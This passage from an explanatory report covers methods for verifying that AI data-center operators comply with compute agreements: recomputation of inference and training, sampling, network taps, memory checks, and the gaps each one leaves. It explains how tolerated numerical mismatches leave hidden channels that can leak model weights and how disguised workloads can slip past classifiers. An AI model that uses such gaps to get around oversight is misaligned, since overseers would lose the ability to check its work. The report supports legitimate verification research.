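| Mining limiter | Failed recognition or a disabled limiter | Makers of mining software | They gained customers by announcing it |
| Tachographs | False input from a sensor | Enforcement authorities | Lorries use public roads, where officers can stop them |
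| Volkswagen | Unrepresentative behaviour during tests | University researchers | They could drive the cars with their own instruments |
| Nikon | False input through an ordinary function | A photographer | Anyone could buy the camera and experiment with it |

None of these conditions holds for a large AI data center. The public can't buy one to experiment with, the operator would gain nothing by revealing that it had fooled a check, and researchers can't take measurements there without permission. A similar failure could therefore go undetected for much longer. Volkswagen's software was in cars from model year 2009 onwards, and regulators didn't notice it for years, even though hundreds of thousands of people were driving those cars.

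Exposed cases also differ from hidden ones. Suppose 100 operators mislead a verifier, 50 with a crude disguise that has a 60% chance of exposure and 50 with a careful one that has a 4% chance. The verifier would discover about 30 crude disguises and 2 careful ones. About 48 of the 68 it missed would be careful, but it could easily conclude from the exposed cases that 94% of disguises are crude. If it retrained a workload classifier on those cases, as Rahman and Tajdari did after each round of their experiment, the classifier would mostly learn to catch operators who were already easy to catch.

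Estimates of undetected cheating are rare and rough. Commercial Motor cites an estimate by the road safety charity Brake that around 100,000 commercial vehicles a year were involved in paperwork fraud, most commonly false tachograph records. The figure is not limited to digital devices. Before 2014, the official record would have shown no sign of cheating by Volkswagen.

These four cases are also biased in the other direction, because they were picked for having failed. Journalists and courts have no reason to report on a tachograph that recorded a week's driving correctly, and a driver deterred from cheating by the device leaves no trace. The cases therefore can't show how often such systems fail or how many people they deter.

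A verifier can get better evidence by having a separate team run disguised training on some of the monitored chips, without telling the analysts which ones, and counting how many runs the analysts miss. This would measure the detection rate, but only for disguises the team had thought of.

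## Checking declared work by recomputation and accounting for the remaining capacity

A verifier can check a computation that the operator has declared by repeating it. Most designs resemble Shavit's procedure for training transcripts, but they can also cover inference. The operator sends the verifier hashes of its records, and the verifier picks some records at random and repeats the work they describe, usually inside a trusted cluster.

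The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, or it could make only those correct. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) propose *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking fine-tuning that chooses the sample using random numbers a public source releases only after the operator has committed. They also point out that the operator can commit to false figures as easily as to true ones, so only repeating the computation tests them.

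A single hash can cover millions of records. The operator hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the operator later reveal one record and prove that it belonged to the set without revealing the others.

Suppose a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random. The probability of finding at least one false record is:

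P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The table shows how many checks are needed for the same chance at other shares of false records.

| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The total number of records hardly matters once it is large, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Sampling suits rules about large amounts of work, because an operator would have to falsify many records to disguise a large training run as inference. It is a poor fit for rules that a single act can break, because if one record in ten million is false, 300 checks have a 0.003% chance of finding it.

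The formula also assumes that a check never rejects a true record. If checks wrongly rejected 0.1% of true records, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The reliability of the checks therefore depends heavily on how exactly the checker can repeat the AI work.

### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units. How it splits them depends on the chip, the software and often how many requests it is handling.

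A tiny numerical difference can change which token a language model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the most likely token.

The main methods for verifying inference accept small differences between declared and recomputed results, while recent work on training tries to eliminate them by constraining how operators compute.

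### Checking inference

Checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time, while the verifier already has the whole text and can run all its tokens through the model at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal state. Every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last hidden layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The verifier runs the same text through the declared model and counts how many of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude. Each record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what the full set of values would need, and the method adds about 0.26 milliseconds per token.

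Honest repetitions on different GPUs and with different software differed in at most 28 values. When the experimenters secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 values differed. A threshold of 38 separated the two groups without error, and the method also detected every substituted model and every use of lower numerical precision in the tests. These changes were fairly large, however, and Ong and colleagues expect a slightly fine-tuned model to be much harder to detect, so a verifier may miss small changes to the weights.

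Nor does the method show which model wrote the text. A smaller model could have written it, with the declared model only reading it afterwards to produce the records. Karvonen and colleagues therefore check the choice of tokens as well. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest sum wins. The random numbers come from a seed. A verifier with the same seed can work out which token should have won, and measure how far the operator's token fell short:

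d = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number from the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the random numbers count. The verifier's token is v, and the token the operator claims is c. If they are the same, d is zero. A small positive value suggests rounding, and a large one suggests a different computation.

In tests on three models, with about a million tokens for each configuration, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The only extra work for the operator is sharing the seed. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly recognise a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to recognise a subtler change, compressing only the model's working memory.

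The check is less sensitive when the verifier's hardware differs from the operator's. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues combined honest runs on two types of GPU to measure normal variation. This variation hid the two smallest changes they tested, a slightly higher temperature and a fault affecting 1% of tokens. Both became detectable again when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, or when it gave more weight to rare, large differences. Even in honest runs, one widely used software package produced differences about as large as those from compressing the working memory. A verifier would have to decide in advance whether using such a package counts as honest.

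A second version of the method compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values. It can recognise the 4-bit model from two tokens, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check how the software chose the tokens. All these methods require the verifier to run the operator's model, so a company with secret weights would have to load them into the trusted cluster.

### What tolerance leaves room for

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest repetitions differ. Across four models, 0.4–1.75% of tokens did not match, and 41–87% of responses contained at least one mismatch, so a verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would often accuse honest operators.

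However, a verifier that tolerates some mismatches will also accept some deliberate ones. Wherever it would accept either of two tokens, the declared model, prompt and seed no longer fully determine the output, and the choice between the tokens can carry information unrelated to the declared work.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated how much hidden data could fit in a model's answers when those answers are checked by recomputation. They studied the theft of a model's weights through its answers, but the same limit applies to other hidden content. For a 30-billion-parameter model, their check left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day. They give the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in the abstract and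 as 10⁻²% in the list of contributions, a hundredfold difference.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add up weak evidence over many responses, because a slow leak may never produce one that looks suspicious by itself. They keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the model, software and kind of prompts don't change after calibration. Some of the slowest leaks still went undetected after 250 responses. The researchers conclude that checking can limit a hidden channel but can't remove it, because an inference server has to send out answers.

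Exact repetition would close this gap. According to Karvonen and colleagues, software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how busy the chip is can make inference exactly repeatable, provided the verifier uses the same model, program and type of chip. The verifier could then require identical tokens. Few operators have only one type of chip and one program, so they expect statistical checks to remain necessary.

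### Repeating training exactly

Tolerance for noise also let forgeries through in proof-of-learning. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the noise instead. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. Two chips usually disagree only in the last digits, which the rounding discards. Occasionally a result lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in the close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

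With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long. For the image classifier, the compressed rounding log took up at least 91 megabytes per step, about as much as the weights. At that rate, a full run of 78,000 steps would produce about 7 terabytes of logs for a very small model. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions per step, but Srivastava and colleagues had no reliable way to predict which ones.

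Exact repetition also makes disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor each put hashes of their weights into a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the disagreement, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step where they disagree, and a judge has to repeat only that step.

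*Verde* (2025) uses this kind of dispute between several trainers doing the same job, at least one of whom must be honest. It relies on RepOps, a software library that makes different chips perform every operation in the same order, so nobody has to log roundings. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any of the run's 80,957 steps on a single Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get the same bits.

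Making the run repeatable made it five to seven times slower. On its 48 H100s, standard software would have processed 1,136,000 tokens a second, while the repeatable version processed 217,500, or 169,400 when it also hashed the model's state at every step. Donaghy and colleagues limited the slowdown by using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, which left the model with a noticeably higher prediction error than an ordinary version trained on the same data. They expect to eliminate most of the slowdown from hashing, but not from the fixed order. The run took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/2,600 of the European threshold.

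The recomputed results must match exactly, but the verifier still has to decide how many steps to check. If the operator altered one step out of 80,957, 300 random checks would find it 0.4% of the time. Missing that step matters because a few documents can be enough to implant a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues published all the data and code in the hope that volunteers will together check every step. A company with a secret model would need a trusted cluster to do this.

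A check may also take more work than repeating one step. If the operator saves its full state every 100 steps, the verifier has to start from the last saved state and repeat about 50 steps on average to reach the step it wants to check. 300 checks would then take about 15,000 steps, nearly a fifth of a run as long as Open-1B's. The verifier can check the extra steps too.

Xia and colleagues tried to save work by using the operator's own telemetry to choose which steps to check. Their verifier checks more of the steps in which the reported error or the size of the weight update looks unusual, along with some others at random. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For finding steps with an altered learning rate (which sets how far the weights move), the telemetry reduced audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. For finding updates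 that the operator had skipped, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks, because skipped updates rarely looked unusual. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the experimenters knew what they had altered when they decided how many steps to check, whereas a real verifier would not know which kind of cheating to expect.

### Undeclared work on the same chips

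All of these checks can succeed while the operator breaks the rule. Every declared answer may be correct, and every declared training step repeatable, but the same chips may have done other work that appears in no record. To rule this out, the verifier has to compare what the chips could have done with what the declared work needed:

unexplained capacity = total capacity − capacity needed for declared work

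Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The verifier confirms a sample of the declared work and estimates that all the declared work needed 6.5 million chip-hours, give or take 5%. That leaves between 375,000 and 1,025,000 chip-hours unexplained. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the upper figure is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, and a hidden run could reach the European threshold in seven months. Honest operators also lose chip-hours to faults and waiting, so the verifier can't treat the whole remainder as hidden work.

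A signed total of operations is more useful here than it was for telling training from inference. The verifier has already confirmed the declared work, so it can subtract the operations that work needed from the total and see how many are left. In the equation from the beginning, C = 6ND + 2NS + W, the verifier now knows most of the terms on the right.

The subtraction is harder if the declared work includes duplicated operations. These can be legitimate, since training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. But repeating a calculation doesn't change the output, so the verifier can't use a matching output to confirm that the chip did the calculation twice. If the verifier counts both calculations, it may count work that never took place, and the operator could use the freed capacity for something else. If it counts only one, an honest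 operator will appear to have capacity left over. Inefficient programs cause the same difficulty, because the verifier can't easily tell whether an operator is wasting capacity or hiding other work.

Open-1B is an extreme example. The run is perfectly checkable, but its chips achieved only about 5% of their theoretical arithmetic speed. Slow software can keep a chip busy without many operations, and nobody suspects the developers of using the remaining capacity for undeclared work. But a verifier that relied on operation counts alone could not rule that out. Exact repetition can therefore make the declared work easier to check while making the remaining capacity harder to account for.

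### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier must confirm that the operator produced its models and outputs as declared, that these comply with the rules, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that no hidden data centers exist. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, the paper proposes six largely independent ways, or layers, to check all four for work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

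| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip ran | Rival states may not trust the chip's makers |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power, to estimate total use while trusted chips repeat samples | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a separate trusted cluster |
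| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted signals and computer intrusions | Others can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues want each layer to eventually be able to verify compliance alone, so that verification would still work if one layer failed. Until researchers have made substantial progress, they expect that operators could get around the three technical layers, and they list open problems in each. For the sensors, these include estimating how efficiently a workload could run on a given cluster, and recognising code or data designed to fool partial repetition. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that energy measurements alone would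 also be too imprecise. The three layers that depend on people could be ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Network taps avoid relying on the chip's own measurements. In a draft design from 2026, optical splitters copy the light in the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. Simple devices that nobody can reprogram hash the copied data. Only the hashes leave the building, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a sealed evaluation system on the operator's premises. This system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the work, and releases only a result in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

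The design aims not to need a chip that both sides trust. Each side would use processors it trusts and compare its results with the other's. The two sides would share only parts without programming, such as splitters and one-way optical links, which both can take apart and inspect. The draft's author considers this more realistic than building a complex chip that two rival governments would accept, because specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for decades to build trusted electronics and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

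A tap records only the data that enters and leaves the servers. If the declared requests account for all the outgoing data, hidden work has no way to deliver its results. But the verifier must find every cable, and because it must allow for some differences when it repeats the declared work, some outgoing data remains unexplained. When a hash or an answer doesn't match, the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling a fault from a violation. Otherwise an operator could blame every discrepancy on a fault, or the agreement could collapse over harmless errors.

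### Filling and wiping memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, so the verifier can also account for memory. It could extend Monfared and colleagues' memory puzzle to all the memory that the declared work doesn't need, using random-looking data that the chip can't recreate in time to answer.

The check would have to cover almost all of the memory. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes, and a small model of one gigabyte takes up 0.005% of that. By the same arithmetic as for false records, the verifier would need to check about 58,000 random pieces to have a 95% chance of noticing that this much was missing. A computer could check that many, but the check would also have to cover memory that the operator, or even the chip's maker, has not fully documented.

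For a memory wipe, the verifier would have the operator overwrite all memory, including the declared model, with random data. After confirming that the random data fill the memory, the verifier would let the operator reload an approved copy of the model. Each wipe would erase anything hidden work had stored since the last one, but it would also interrupt the declared service. If a wipe took 30 seconds and happened every five minutes, the operator would lose a tenth of its capacity.

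### How much the verifier would have to account for

An informal analysis from 2026, the result of about a week's research, asks how strict such measures would have to be to slow AI training substantially while allowing inference to continue. It concludes that with current training methods, any one of the following would probably be enough:

- Verifiers account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory.
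- Operators wipe the memory every few minutes.
- Repetition of outputs leaves less than 0.01% of the outgoing data for hidden content.

These are one person's estimates and have not been tested by experiment, but they give a sense of how far present methods have to go. Rinberg and colleagues' limit of 0.5% is fifty times the third threshold of 0.01%. For a rack that sends out 20 kilobytes of text a second, 0.5% is 8.6 megabytes a day and 0.01% is about 170 kilobytes a day.

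The 95% threshold is also hard to meet. Even without any disguise, the best estimates of training computation from a chip's own readings had a median error of about 10%, twice the 5% that may go unaccounted for. Yet 95% may not be strict enough for a rule based on a compute threshold. An operator with 100,000 chips would still have 5,000 unaccounted for, enough to complete a training run just under the European threshold in about two months.

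When the analysis appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds, and thought that memory wipes might prove impractical. In a later note, he or she judged it feasible to develop the measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months. The note names memory checks and the repetition of outputs as probably workable. Individual parts have already reached different stages:

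| Part | What researchers have tested | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating inference | Software for open models, with statistical tolerance | Hidden content below 0.01% |
| Repeating training | A complete run with 1.6 billion parameters, exactly repeatable | The same for a leading company's model at an acceptable speed |
| Sampling after commitment | An audit of fine-tuning with 7 billion parameters | Sampling from a public random source in that system |
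| Network taps | Ordinary optical parts, used for other purposes | The complete system of taps, hashes and sealed evaluation |
| Capacity accounting | Power and energy measurements on small numbers of chips | An error below 5% across a data center |
| Memory challenges | Blocks of 60 gigabytes on an H100 | Nearly complete coverage of a rack |
| Memory wipes | Nothing at the required scale | The whole procedure |

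Even a complete system would cover only the data centers that the verifier knows about. The draft design for network taps leaves hidden ones to other methods, and the analysis assumes that a government might conceal about 5% of its computing power. The 95% threshold follows from this assumption, because an operator that already hides 5% of its computing power gains comparatively little from using another few percent of its known chips. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of concealed military equipment, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%. If the hidden share were 15%, the verifier could account for every known chip and still miss three times as much computation as the analysis allows for.
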